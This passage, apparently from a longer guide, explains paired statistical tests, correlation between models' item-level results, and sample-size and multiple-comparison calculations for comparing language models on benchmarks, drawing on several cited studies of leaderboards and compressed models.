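A rule that flagged any version with more than 5% of its results changed would flag both. McNemar's test flags only the second, which lost 0.8 points of accuracy. Even without compression, running the same model on different hardware changed 2.7% of the results because of rounding errors.

Adding up the discordant items from several benchmarks works well if the loss is spread evenly across them, but it can hide a loss on one small benchmark. Another compressed version lost 577 items and gained 549 overall, for a p-value of 0.21. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lost 17 and gained only 4. Fisher's method, which combines the p-values from each benchmark, gave a p-value of 0.013.

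Kübler and colleagues suggest running both tests along with a third that looks for the single most significant drop, and flagging the model if any of them is significant. This catches more kinds of damage. However, with a 5% cut-off for each test, the overall false-positive rate could reach 15%, though it was usually lower in their simulations.

### Scores that are not right or wrong

Some benchmarks give partial credit, such as a score between 0 and 1 for how closely a summary matches a reference text. McNemar's test can't use such scores directly. An evaluator could count any score above 0.5 as a pass, or count how often each model scores higher, but both methods lose information because they treat 0.9 against 0.1 the same as 0.6 against 0.4.

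The paired z-test still works with graded scores if there are many items. A permutation test avoids the normal approximation. It relies on the idea that if the two models are interchangeable, swapping their scores on any item should make no difference. A swap reverses the sign of the item's difference, so the test goes as follows:

1. Calculate the average difference between the models' scores.
2. Reverse the sign of each item's difference with probability one half, and calculate the average again.
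3. Repeat step 2 many times, for example 100,000.
4. Count how often the shuffled average is at least as extreme as the real one. Add 1 to this count and to the number of shuffles, then divide the first by the second to get the p-value.

Adding 1 counts the real result as one of the possible shuffles and prevents a p-value of zero. With right-or-wrong scores, the random sign reversals are equivalent to the coin tosses in McNemar's test, so the permutation test gives the same p-value as the exact McNemar's test, apart from a little random error.

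Kübler and colleagues compared these options on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They scored answers by their overlap with correct ones. Storing Llama 3.1 8B's weights in 4-bit numbers lowered its average score from 59.2% to 55.3%. The permutation test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.00001, counting wins and losses gave 0.023, and converting the scores to passes and fails gave 0.042. All three methods detected the loss, but the last two could easily have missed a smaller one.

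With graded scores, the permutation test's error rate is only approximately correct when the models have equal averages but are not interchangeable on each item. For example, A might be slightly better on most items and much worse on a few. This can't happen with right-or-wrong scores, because equal averages mean that wins and losses are equally common.

A paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the average difference without assuming that the models are interchangeable. It draws n items at random from the benchmark's n items, allowing repeats, and calculates the average difference on the new set. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the resulting averages is the 95% confidence interval. Each draw must take both models' scores on an item together, since drawing them separately would lose the pairing. Kotawala recommends this method for graded scores.

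On the HellaSwag pair, the 95% bootstrap interval contains zero, while the ordinary paired interval runs from 0.003 to 0.91 points and just excludes it. The likely reason is that Gemma's lead in each bootstrap draw is a whole number of items. By the normal approximation, about 2.6% of draws have a lead of zero or less, slightly more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at the lower end, so the interval starts at exactly zero.

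The bootstrap can only resample the observed results, so it can't make up for a small benchmark. If two models agree on all 30 items, every resample gives a difference of zero.

### A Bayesian paired model

For models tested on the same items, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a paired version of their Bayesian method. They assume that each model has a hidden score on every item and passes the item if that score is above zero. Each model's hidden scores follow a bell curve, centered so that the share above zero equals the model's pass rate, and the two models' scores on the same item can be correlated.

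The method starts by assuming that all pass rates are equally likely and that the correlation is probably positive, with an average of one third. It then makes 10,000 random guesses at the two pass rates and the correlation, and weights each guess by how well it predicts the four counts in the 2×2 table. The interval is the middle 95% of the weighted differences in pass rate.

The output also includes the probability that A is better than B, which a p-value does not provide. In the running example it would be about 98%. The guessing procedure suits small benchmarks best. With 1,000 items, hardly any of 10,000 random guesses would fit the results closely, so an evaluator would need far more guesses or a different method of calculation.

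Bowyer and colleagues tested the method on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They drew 100 combinations of pass rates and correlation, and simulated 200 benchmarks of each size for every combination. The Bayesian intervals contained the true difference about as often as they should. On the smaller benchmarks, the ordinary paired interval and the paired bootstrap contained it much less often than they should.

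The simulation favoured the Bayesian method because it drew pass rates and correlations from the same distributions that the method assumes, which guarantees that a Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average. When Bowyer and colleagues ran simulations that broke these assumptions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones and often did better. The evidence against the ordinary interval on small benchmarks is therefore strong. It is less clear that the Bayesian method beats a simple correction such as Bonett and Price's, which was not among the main methods compared.

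### What evaluation software computes

Some evaluation software now runs paired tests by default. NVIDIA's *Comparing Evaluation Runs* describes a command called nel compare, which matches two models' results item by item and applies the exact version of McNemar's test to look for losses. It then gives one of four verdicts:

- **PASS:** there is no evidence of a meaningful loss.
- **WARN:** the change is significant but smaller than a chosen threshold.
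- **BLOCK:** the loss is significant and larger than the threshold.
- **INCONCLUSIVE:** there are too few paired results to detect a loss of that size.

The default threshold is 5 points, so if B were an update of A in the running example, its significant 3-point loss would produce only a warning. That threshold is lenient for compressed models, where developers often care about much smaller losses, and NVIDIA suggests 1 point for these models. If a developer runs each item several times, the command matches each repeat separately, although repeats of one item are not independent.

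A t-test on the item-level differences is nearly identical to the paired z-test, which gives almost the same result as McNemar's test. NVIDIA argues that McNemar's test is far more sensitive than a t-test on overall accuracy because agreeing items dilute the t-test's signal. This is misleading, because the loss of sensitivity comes from ignoring the pairing.

The evalci library by Chandrahas offers a permutation test, a bootstrap test and McNemar's test, and reports a bootstrap interval with each. For McNemar's test, it uses the exact version below 25 discordant items and the continuity-corrected version above. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both versions, which will miss some differences that the mid-p version would detect. For example, the library would report p = 0.054 for the HellaSwag pair.

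The LM Evaluation Harness provides the score on each item, which is all a paired test needs. Evalci can read these scores directly, and Kübler and colleagues have published a script that runs their one-sided tests on them. For small benchmarks, Bowyer and colleagues provide a Python library, bayes_evals, that implements their Bayesian methods.

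## How much difference does pairing make on real benchmarks?

Pairing typically halves the variance of the estimated difference in pass rate between two unrelated models with similar pass rates, which makes the standard error about 30% smaller. It can cut the variance to a fifth or less when the models are two versions of the same system. The size of the reduction depends on how strongly the two models' scores on the same items are correlated, which several researchers have measured.

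### The halving rule

The typical correlation of about 0.5 comes from Wang, who compared more than 100,000 pairs of models item by item on many benchmarks. On most of them, the variance of the difference on one item follows a simple rule:

Variance of the difference ≈ p(1 − p)

Here p is the pass rate of one of the two models. The result is half the variance for two independent samples. The plots supporting the rule leave out pairs more than five standard errors apart, because the better model in those pairs is already clear. The rule therefore describes models with fairly similar pass rates.

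The standard error of the gap is then about the same as that of a single pass rate, so a reader can estimate it from a published score and the number of items. Wang works this out for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and two models that each pass about half of them:

| Method | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 6 points | 11 points |
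| Independent samples, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

A model needs a lead of 18 problems to be significantly better under the independent-samples formula, and 13 with pairing. In the rows with averaged answers, each model answers every problem many times, which removes most of the randomness in its score.

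### The Llama 3 intervals

Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models gave confidence intervals for many benchmark scores, which is unusual. In the table that Wang criticises, the intervals extend about 7 points either side of each score. Each interval describes a single model's score, so readers who use the intervals to compare two models can easily demand too much evidence of a difference.

If two models have such intervals, the gap between them must reach 14 points before the intervals stop overlapping. The independent-samples test requires a gap of about 10 points (7 × √2), which is more than many of the gaps in the table. Under the halving rule, a paired test requires only about 7 points. Wang adds that the printed intervals contain no new information, since anyone can calculate them from the pass rate and the number of items.

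Miller found two other problems with the same report. It used the formula p(1 − p)/n even for benchmarks with partial credit, which makes those intervals too wide. Scores between 0 and 1 with an average of p have a variance below p(1 − p) unless every score is exactly 0 or 1. The intervals are probably too narrow on reading-comprehension benchmarks, where several questions share a passage.

### A second measurement

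Kotawala studied five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, a chat version of each, and a chat version of Mistral 7B. The benchmarks were ARC-Challenge (science questions), HellaSwag, Winogrande (working out what a word in a sentence refers to) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Five models form ten pairs, so the four benchmarks gave 40 comparisons.

For each comparison, Kotawala divided the variance under the independent-samples formula by the paired variance. When the two pass rates are equal, this ratio is 1/(1 − ρ), and the real ratios were very close to that formula. The median was 2.15:

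| | Lowest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance ratio | 1.33 | 1.60 | 2.15 | 2.75 | 5.39 |
| Correlation (ρ) | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| True standard error compared with the halving rule | 23% larger | 12% larger | 4% smaller | 15% smaller | 39% smaller |

The two studies agree on the typical case, since a ratio of 2 means a correlation of 0.5 and a ratio of 2.15 means 0.53. For half of the pairs, the halving rule gives a standard error within about 15% of the true one. That is accurate enough for reading a leaderboard, but using the item-level results is better when they are available, because individual pairs can be far from the typical value.

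Newer models may behave similarly. In May 2026, Kotawala ran four models through commercial services on a sample of MMLU-Pro. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2 had a correlation of 0.48 on the 1,350 items that all four models completed.

### Why about one half?

Wang offers a simple model to explain the number. Suppose two AI models have the same probability u of passing a given item, and u varies from item to item. Given u, their results are independent. The covariance between their scores is then the variance of u.

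The remaining question is how u is distributed. Wang uses a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, in which many items are either nearly always passed or nearly always failed, with fewer in between. For this distribution:

Variance of u = p(1 − p)/2

This is half of p(1 − p), the total variance of one score, so the correlation is 0.5. If u were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's example, the correlation would be one third. The Beta distribution fits the real pass probabilities well, although weak models need a different shape, with fewer items at the extremes.

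In this account, 0.5 is also the correlation between two separate runs of the same model. Random answers limit how high the correlation can go, however similar the two models are. Wang's results site shows this limit for 150 models from training runs, tested on two sets of real software tasks:

| | Items | Standard error of one pass rate | Standard error of the gap if independent | Paired standard error | ρ |
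|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 points | 3.1 points | 1.9 points | about 0.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 1.6 points | 2.3 points | 1.5 points | about 0.6 |

Nearly the same tasks are hard for these models. If each model's score on each task were averaged over enough attempts to remove the randomness, the standard error of the gap would fall to about 0.2 points on both benchmarks. With one answer per task, the correlation stays near 0.6 because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

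The Beta account doesn't explain everything. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, Wang lowered the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The answers became more consistent, and real differences between models on particular items accounted for more of the noise. The total noise stayed almost the same, although under the Beta account all of it comes from random answers. The data therefore support the halving rule better than the theory does.

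### Where pairing helps less

Guessing weakens the correlation between two models' scores, because when both guess on a multiple-choice item, whether one is right doesn't depend on whether the other is. Wang found that when models score close to chance on MMLU, the variance of the gap is closer to the independent-samples value than to the value the halving rule gives.

A smaller study, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), compared six older open models with 6 to 7 billion parameters on 1,497 items from MMLU-Pro, a test where most items have ten options. The models scored between 24% and 29%. The independent-samples formula gives a standard error of about 1.6 points for the gap between any two models, while the paired standard errors ranged from 1.13 to 1.40 points.

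These figures imply correlations from about 0.26 to 0.50, with an average near 0.35. The lowest was between Qwen1.5 7B Chat and Mistral 7B, which come from different developers. The highest was between Yi 6B and its own chat version, yet that level is typical of unrelated models elsewhere. Lucky guesses are probably part of the reason these correlations are low. Much stronger models on the full MMLU-Pro had correlations of at least 0.45 in every pair Kotawala examined.

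### Two versions of one model

Compression experiments show the largest gains from pairing. Before testing compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Kübler and colleagues made four changes that should have had no effect on the answers:

| Change | Items whose result changed | One-sided p-value for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Running the same command again | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| Using one graphics processor instead of eight | 2.4% | 0.56 |
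| Using an older type of processor | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| Using different software to run the model | 2.8% | 0.79 |

Rounding errors are again the cause, since they can change a model's choice of word. In the simple rerun, 328 of the 331 changed results were on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, probably because the model writes out long solutions there and an early change of wording can affect the rest. The changes went in both directions about equally, and none of the four versions was significantly worse than the original.

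Pairing helps so much here because the paired variance depends on the discordant items, and there are few of them. For two models with a pass rate near p:

Variance ratio ≈ 2p(1 − p)/(share of items on which the models disagree)

At a pass rate of 50%, the numerator of this fraction is 0.5. If two models disagree on a quarter of the items, the fraction equals 2, which matches the halving rule. If they disagree on only 1%, it equals 50.

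The full counts that Kübler and colleagues published make it possible to check this on real models:

| Comparison with the original model | Items that changed | ρ | Standard error if independent | Paired standard error | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple rerun | 1.3% | 0.97 | 0.44 points | 0.07 points | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, weights and internal signals in 8-bit numbers | 4.2% | 0.91 | 0.49 points | 0.14 points | 12 |
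| Llama 3.1 8B, key-value cache in 8-bit numbers | 9.0% | 0.81 | 0.44 points | 0.19 points | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, weights in 4-bit numbers | 12.6% | 0.74 | 0.44 points | 0.22 points | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base model, half of the weights removed | 21.0% | 0.51 | 0.41 points | 0.29 points | 2.1 |

The last model started from the same weights as the original, but after pruning and retraining it was no more correlated with the original than an unrelated model. Pairing helps when two models give the same results, and a shared origin doesn't guarantee that. In another case, a probable software bug cut the pass rate of a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B from 57% to 18%, and the compressed model's correlation with the original was only 0.04.

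The key-value cache row shows how the calculation works. Compressing the cache lowered the pass rate on the 25,282 items from 42.43% to 41.65%, a loss of 0.79 points before rounding. The independent-samples formula gives:

√[(0.4243 × 0.5757 + 0.4165 × 0.5835)/25,282] = 0.44 points

The loss is then 1.8 standard errors, and the one-sided p-value is 0.037. The paired calculation uses the 1,241 items that the model lost and the 1,042 that it gained:

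√(1,241 + 1,042)/25,282 = 0.19 points

The loss is now 4.2 standard errors, and the exact one-sided p-value is 0.000017. A developer who used a two-sided independent-samples test would get p = 0.07 and might attribute the loss to chance.

Kübler and colleagues contrast their test with an informal rule from earlier work by Dutta and colleagues, which treats a loss of up to 2 points as negligible. Only two of the 13 compressed versions in the experiments lost more than that, but the paired tests flagged eight. A loss of half a point may not matter to users, but a developer needs to know that it is real before weighing it against the savings from compression.

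### Graded scores and closed models

Nearly all of these measurements come from items that a model either passes or fails. Wang cautions that the halving rule may not carry over to other kinds of scores, and Kotawala's leaderboard results cover only right-or-wrong items. Pairing still helps with graded scores whenever the correlation is positive, but the size of the benefit is unknown for, say, ratings of essays or summaries. The Beta account doesn't apply there, because it relies on every score being 0 or 1.

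The evidence also comes mostly from open models, since researchers need each model's result on every item and few companies publish these results for their best systems. Kotawala's test of commercial models is an exception, but it included only four models and one benchmark. More than half of the 3,000 items were excluded because at least one model returned an error, and the remaining items may not be typical.

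Wang mentions two further exceptions. Distilled models, which developers train on another model's outputs, tend to have less extreme pass probabilities than other models with the same pass rate. On SWE-bench Verified, two SWE-Fixer results also departed from the trend because the system applied a fixed filter instead of drawing a new answer from the model, so the results lacked the usual amount of randomness.

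### When does pairing change the verdict?

Pairing can change the conclusion only when the gap between the models is large enough for the paired test to detect but too small for the independent-samples test. With 1,000 items and pass rates near 70%, the independent-samples test requires a gap of 4 points, while the paired test requires 2.8 points if the correlation between the two models' item scores is 0.5 and 1.3 points if it is 0.9.

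Kotawala published the counts for the ten best open models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 items. These are the results for neighbours in the ranking, with two-sided p-values:

| Ranks | Gap | ρ | Independent-samples p-value | Paired p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 points | 0.92 | 0.04 | below 0.000001 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 points | 0.93 | 0.003 | below 0.000001 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 points | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
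| 4 and 5 | 6.61 points | 0.46 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 points | 0.45 | 0.003 | 0.00005 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.08 points | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.91 points | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.000006 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 points | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.007 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.22 points | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

The independent-samples test finds four significant gaps, and the paired test finds two more, both under 1 point. The top four models all belong to the Calme family, as their names suggest, and their correlations are 0.92 or higher. The correlation falls to 0.46 between the fourth model and the fifth, Reflection 70B, which comes from a different developer.

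A larger gap isn't always stronger evidence. The seventh model leads the eighth by 0.91 points, half the fifth model's lead over the sixth, but the evidence for the smaller lead is stronger because the seventh and eighth models rarely disagree. Some gaps are still compatible with chance even when the two models' results are highly correlated. For example, the third and fourth models disagree on only 52 items, which split 32 to 20. All of these p-values are also calculated as if the items were unrelated, which makes some of them too small.

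The HellaSwag comparison of Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B was borderline on McNemar's test but is far from significant on the independent-samples test, with a p-value of 0.40. The correlation between the two models' results is 0.81.

A one-sided paired test on the combined counts detects losses in seven of the 13 compressed models of Kübler and colleagues, while a one-sided independent-samples test detects five. The two losses that only the paired test detects are both in Llama 3.3 70B. Storing the model's weights and internal signals as 8-bit numbers lowered its score by 0.61 points, with a p-value of 0.00001 from the paired test and 0.11 from the independent-samples test. Compressing its key-value cache lowered its score by 0.29 points, with p-values of 0.025 and 0.28 respectively.

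For the six weaker models studied by Mandujano Reyes, pairing matters more once the significance cut-off accounts for the number of comparisons. Five of the 15 pairs of models differ significantly at the 5% level with either test, and Mandujano Reyes concludes that pairing barely matters for the individual comparisons. But testing 15 pairs calls for a stricter cut-off. A Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.33%. At that cut-off, three pairs differ significantly with the paired test, but only one does with the independent-samples test. Pairing also strengthened the evidence that the six models differ at all. In a single test of whether they have equal pass rates, it lowered the p-value from 0.013 to 0.0005.

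## How many items are needed to detect a given gap?

To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between pass rates of 65% and 60%, an evaluator needs about 734 items if both models answer the same ones and their results have a correlation of 0.5. If each model gets its own items, the evaluator needs about 1,468 per model. Detecting smaller gaps requires far more items, and many leaderboards rank models on benchmarks that are too small to separate them reliably.

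### One formula for both designs

A true gap has an 80% chance of being significant at the 5% level if it is 2.80 standard errors wide. The standard error is √(V/n), where V is the variance of the difference between the models' scores on one item. Setting the gap δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives:

n = 2.80² × V/δ² = 7.85 × V/δ²

The two designs use different values of V:

Independent samples: V = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)

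Paired data: V = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

The only difference is the last term, which is twice the covariance. For pass rates of 65% and 60%, the first two terms are 0.2275 and 0.24, which sum to 0.4675, and δ² is 0.0025. A correlation of 0.3 lowers V to 0.327.

| Design | Items on which the models disagree | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | | 1,468 per model |
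| Paired, ρ = 0.3 | 33% | 1,028 |
| Paired, ρ = 0.5 | 24% | 734 |
| Paired, ρ = 0.7 | 14% | 441 |

Testing each model on separate items requires writing 2,936 items in total. At ρ = 0.5, giving both models the same items cuts the number of items to a quarter and the number of model answers to half.

Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap quadruples the number of items. These are rounded requirements for pass rates near 70%:

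| True gap | Independent samples, per model | Paired, ρ = 0.5 | Paired, models disagree on 10% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,300 | 660 | 310 |
| 3 points | 3,700 | 1,800 | 860 |
| 2 points | 8,200 | 4,100 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 33,000 | 16,500 | 7,800 |

In the running example, A's 3-point lead on 1,000 items was significant on the paired test. But if the true gap is 3 points, a new set of 1,000 items would give a significant result only about 55% of the time.

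Kotawala checked the paired formula on three pairs of real models with gaps of 6 to 10 points, by drawing 1,000 random samples of the prescribed size from their results. McNemar's test detected the gap in 80% to 83% of the samples. With 20% fewer items, it detected the gap in about 70% of samples.

### Which correlation should a planner assume?

The paired formula needs a value for ρ before the models have run. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular benchmarks. For the 5-point gap, the required number of items falls from 1,028 at ρ = 0.3 to 441 at ρ = 0.7, so a cautious planner would assume a value near 0.3.

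A small trial can narrow the range. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) suggest measuring how often the models agree on a validation set, a separate set of items used during model development. They found that, for models submitted to the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD 2.0, agreement rates on the validation set had a correlation of 0.99 with those on the test set. This method works only if the two sets contain similar items and the developers have not trained on the validation set.

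### A calculator mistake that halves the answer

Many sample-size calculators handle only independent samples. If the two pass rates are similar, an evaluator can multiply the calculator's per-group result by (1 − ρ) to get the number of shared items. For pass rates of 65% and 60%, a common method that compares the rates on a transformed scale gives 1,471 items per group. With ρ = 0.3, multiplying by 0.7 gives 1,030 shared items, almost the same as the correct 1,028.

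Multiplying a one-sample result by 0.7 gives too few items. A one-sample calculation compares one model with a fixed, known rate, so it includes only one model's variance. Here it gives 736 items, and multiplying by 0.7 reduces that to 515, half of what the comparison needs. A test on 515 items would have about 51% power.

Kotawala warns that G*Power (2020), a free sample-size program, and R's pwr package both return 736 per group, which can lead users to make the mistake. Published output from both programs contradicts this claim.

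In an example from UVA StatLab's *Proportion tests*, R's pwr package gives 567 per group for rates of 5% and 10% with 90% power, while the one-sample formula would give 284. UCLA's computing office, OARC, used G*Power to compare rates of 30% and 15% and got 121 per group, while the one-sample formula would give 59. Both results are about twice the one-sample figure, so both programs include the variance of both groups, and their results can safely be multiplied by (1 − ρ).

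One-sample settings and formulas can understate the number of items needed. In statsmodels, a Python library, setting the ratio of the two sample sizes to zero makes the calculation one-sample. Kotawala also quotes a formula from Jacob Cohen's 1988 textbook on power that gives 736. Anyone who uses it as quoted should double the result before adjusting for the correlation.

A calculator made for paired data avoids the problem. Stata's *power pairedproportions* accepts either the two pass rates and the correlation, or the expected shares of the two kinds of discordant items. G*Power has a separate option for McNemar's test.

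### Miller's 1,000-question recommendation

Miller recommends that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example that requires 969 to detect a 3-point gap. Miller states in the section on power that the formula behind this example assumes a paired analysis, and the formula subtracts the covariance. With one answer per item, it is the same as the paired formula above. Although Kotawala describes Miller's formula as unpaired, Kotawala's median variance ratio of 2.15 is still correct as a comparison with the independent-samples formula.

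The example does inherit Miller's arithmetic error about a correlation of 0.5, so it uses a variance of 1/9 instead of 1/12. The correct requirement is:

7.85 × (1/12)/0.03² = 727 questions

Miller has posted only one version of the paper, from November 2024, so the error remains uncorrected.

The same slip affects a second example, which has 198 questions. Miller calculates that averaging ten answers per question instead of using one would lower the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With the correct variance, the figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the original figures and calls them empirical, although Miller derived them from assumed variances.

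For most benchmarks, 1,000 questions are too few to detect a 3-point gap, although correcting the error might suggest they are more than enough. Miller's first example assumes that each score is the model's probability of answering correctly, which varies much less than a score of 0 or 1. For right-or-wrong scores with pass rates near 50% and a correlation of 0.5, V is about 0.25, so detecting the gap takes about 2,200 questions.

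### Are existing benchmarks large enough?

Card and colleagues raised this problem in 2020, when researchers were competing over small improvements on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They estimated the smallest gap that McNemar's test could detect with 80% power on each test, and compared it with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new record:

| Test | Items | Smallest detectable gap | Average claimed improvement |
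|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 points | 3.89 points |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 points | 0.36 points |

The first three tests were too small to reliably detect the improvements researchers were reporting. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of all the claimed improvements came from comparisons with adequate power. Most of the papers had not reported a significance test.

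Low power also makes significant results misleading. Suppose A's true lead in the running example were only 1 point. With a standard error of 1.45 points, an observed lead would have to exceed 2.8 points to be significant, so every significant lead for A would be more than 2.8 times the true lead. About 4% of the significant results would favor B.

More recently, Kotawala counted how many leaderboard comparisons have too few items. Kotawala calls a pair of models "unresolved" if the benchmark has fewer items than the formula requires to detect a true gap of the observed size. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 pairs were unresolved. They were all seven pairs with gaps of 2 points or less and four of the ten with gaps of 2 to 5 points; none had a larger gap. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs were unresolved, even though the benchmark has 12,032 items.

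### Why this count is not a second p-value

The count is not evidence beyond the p-values, because both come from the same z value. The formula requires a gap of 2.80 standard errors, so a pair is unresolved exactly when its paired z is below 2.80, which corresponds to a p-value above about 0.005. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair the measure adds no information to the p-value.

Two models can therefore differ significantly and still be labeled unresolved. The eighth model on MMLU-Pro leads the ninth with a p-value of 0.007, but the formula requires 13,086 items, slightly more than the benchmark has. For Gemma's lead over Llama on HellaSwag (p = 0.049), it requires 20,255 items, twice the actual number. The label means that a benchmark of this size would often miss a gap that small. It doesn't cancel a significant result or show that two models are equal.

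Card and colleagues warn against calculating power from the observed result, because the observed gap is uncertain. A result exactly at the 5% cut-off appears to have had 50% power, whatever the true gap is. A better approach is to choose the smallest gap that would matter in practice and calculate how many items are needed to detect it.

If the benchmark already exists, the evaluator can instead calculate its smallest detectable gap from the share of discordant items, d:

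Smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.80 × √(d/n)

The fifth and sixth models on MMLU-Pro disagree on 26% of items, so the smallest gap the benchmark can detect between them is about 1.3 points. The third and fourth disagree on only 0.4% of items, so a gap of about 0.17 points is detectable.

*PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of routing decisions in twelve languages, reports such a calculation with a stricter 1% cut-off, which raises the 2.80 in the formula to 3.42. Its top five fine-tuned systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of 322 items, so the detectable gap is 3.6 points, more than the largest gap among them. For a single language with about 26 items, the formula gives a detectable gap of 34 points if two systems disagree on a quarter of the items, but the gap between those systems can't exceed 25 points. They would have six or seven discordant items, too few to reach the 1% level on the exact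 McNemar's test even if all of them favored one system. *PolyRoute* sensibly does not rank systems by language.

### Testing many pairs at once

If 40 pairs of models had no real differences, tests at the 5% level would still produce two significant results on average. A leaderboard that makes many comparisons therefore needs a stricter cut-off, and there are three common ways to set one:

- **Bonferroni** uses the same cut-off, 5%/m, for all m tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%.
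- **Holm** gives the same guarantee but compares the smallest p-value with 5%/m, the next with 5%/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. It never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni.
- **Benjamini–Hochberg** limits the expected share of false positives among the reported differences, usually to 5%. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 5%/m, and reports the k smallest as significant.

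Six of the nine neighbouring pairs on MMLU-Pro differ significantly without a correction. The largest p-value among these six is 0.007, for the eighth model's lead over the ninth. That lead is not significant under Bonferroni, whose cut-off is 0.0056. It is significant under Holm, because the cut-off for the sixth-smallest of nine p-values is 5%/4, or 0.0125. It is also significant under Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm is a better default than Bonferroni when even one false positive would do serious harm, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a large leaderboard where a few are tolerable.

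A stricter cut-off also raises the number of items needed. For 40 tests, the Bonferroni correction raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors, so 2.11 times as many items are needed. The number of unresolved pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard then rises from 11 to 14.

On MMLU-Pro, the number of unresolved pairs stays at four with a correction for the nine neighbouring pairs, though it rises if the calculation allows for related items. Kotawala correctly says that these four also remain unresolved with a correction for all 45 possible pairs, but the published figures imply a fifth. The larger correction multiplies the required number of items by 2.14, so comparing the fifth and sixth models takes about 12,400 items instead of 5,787, which is more than the benchmark has. The fifth model's lead over the sixth is still significant, because its p-value of 0.00005 is far below the corrected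 cut-off of 0.0011.

On *PolyRoute*, 55 of 78 pairs of systems differ significantly at the 1% level, and 48 still do after a Bonferroni correction. The problem is worse for AI agents, which evaluators often test on a few dozen long, expensive tasks. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, compared 5,371 pairs of agent runs on seven benchmarks, using the exact McNemar's test and a Benjamini–Hochberg correction on each benchmark:

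| Benchmark | Tasks | Smallest gap that could ever be significant, uncorrected | Pairs with no significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 307 | 2.0 points | 21.9% |
| GAIA | 165 | 3.6 points | 32.4% |
| SciCode | 65 | 9.2 points | 100% |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 12.0 points | 79.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 12.5 points | 40.1% |
| CORE-Bench | 45 | 13.3 points | 67.5% |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 18.2 points | 100% |

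The third column assumes that the agents disagree on six tasks and one agent wins all six. Ordinary pairs need a much larger gap. With 48 tasks, pass rates near 60% and a correlation of 0.5, the paired test has 80% power only for gaps of about 20 points or more. SciCode has more tasks than SWE-bench Verified Mini but separates none of its pairs, so the number of tasks isn't the only influence. This is probably because Srinivasan and Menzies counted only fully solved SciCode problems, which may leave most agents with similarly low scores.

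On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the highest-scoring run cost $170.78, and another run scored 14.6 points lower for $34.16. The difference in scores was not significant, so a buyer can't tell from these 48 tasks whether the more expensive agent is better. But the gap is wide enough that the buyer should test both agents on more tasks before assuming the cheaper one is as good.

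## When is the independent-samples test the right choice?

The two-proportion z-test is the right choice when each model answers its own random draw of items. It is also a common fallback when both models answered the same items but only their total scores are available. A significant result is then still valid unless the models' results are negatively correlated, but a non-significant result is inconclusive.

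### Separate items for each model

Suppose an evaluator shuffles 2,000 items and gives the first 1,000 to model A and the rest to model B. If the 2,000 items are a random draw from the item population, the difficulty of A's items is unrelated to the difficulty of B's. The covariance between the two models' accuracies is therefore zero, and the z-test's standard error is correct. Card and colleagues recommend a two-sample test of proportions for this design, in which the models' items come from the same source but aren't necessarily the same.

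The test also works for an evaluator who cares only about those 2,000 items. If A gets an easier half, B gets a harder one, which makes the gap between their pass rates more variable. But because each model answers half of all the items the evaluator cares about, each pass rate varies less than the formula assumes. The two effects cancel if A's advantage is the same on every item. Otherwise, the test is slightly conservative.

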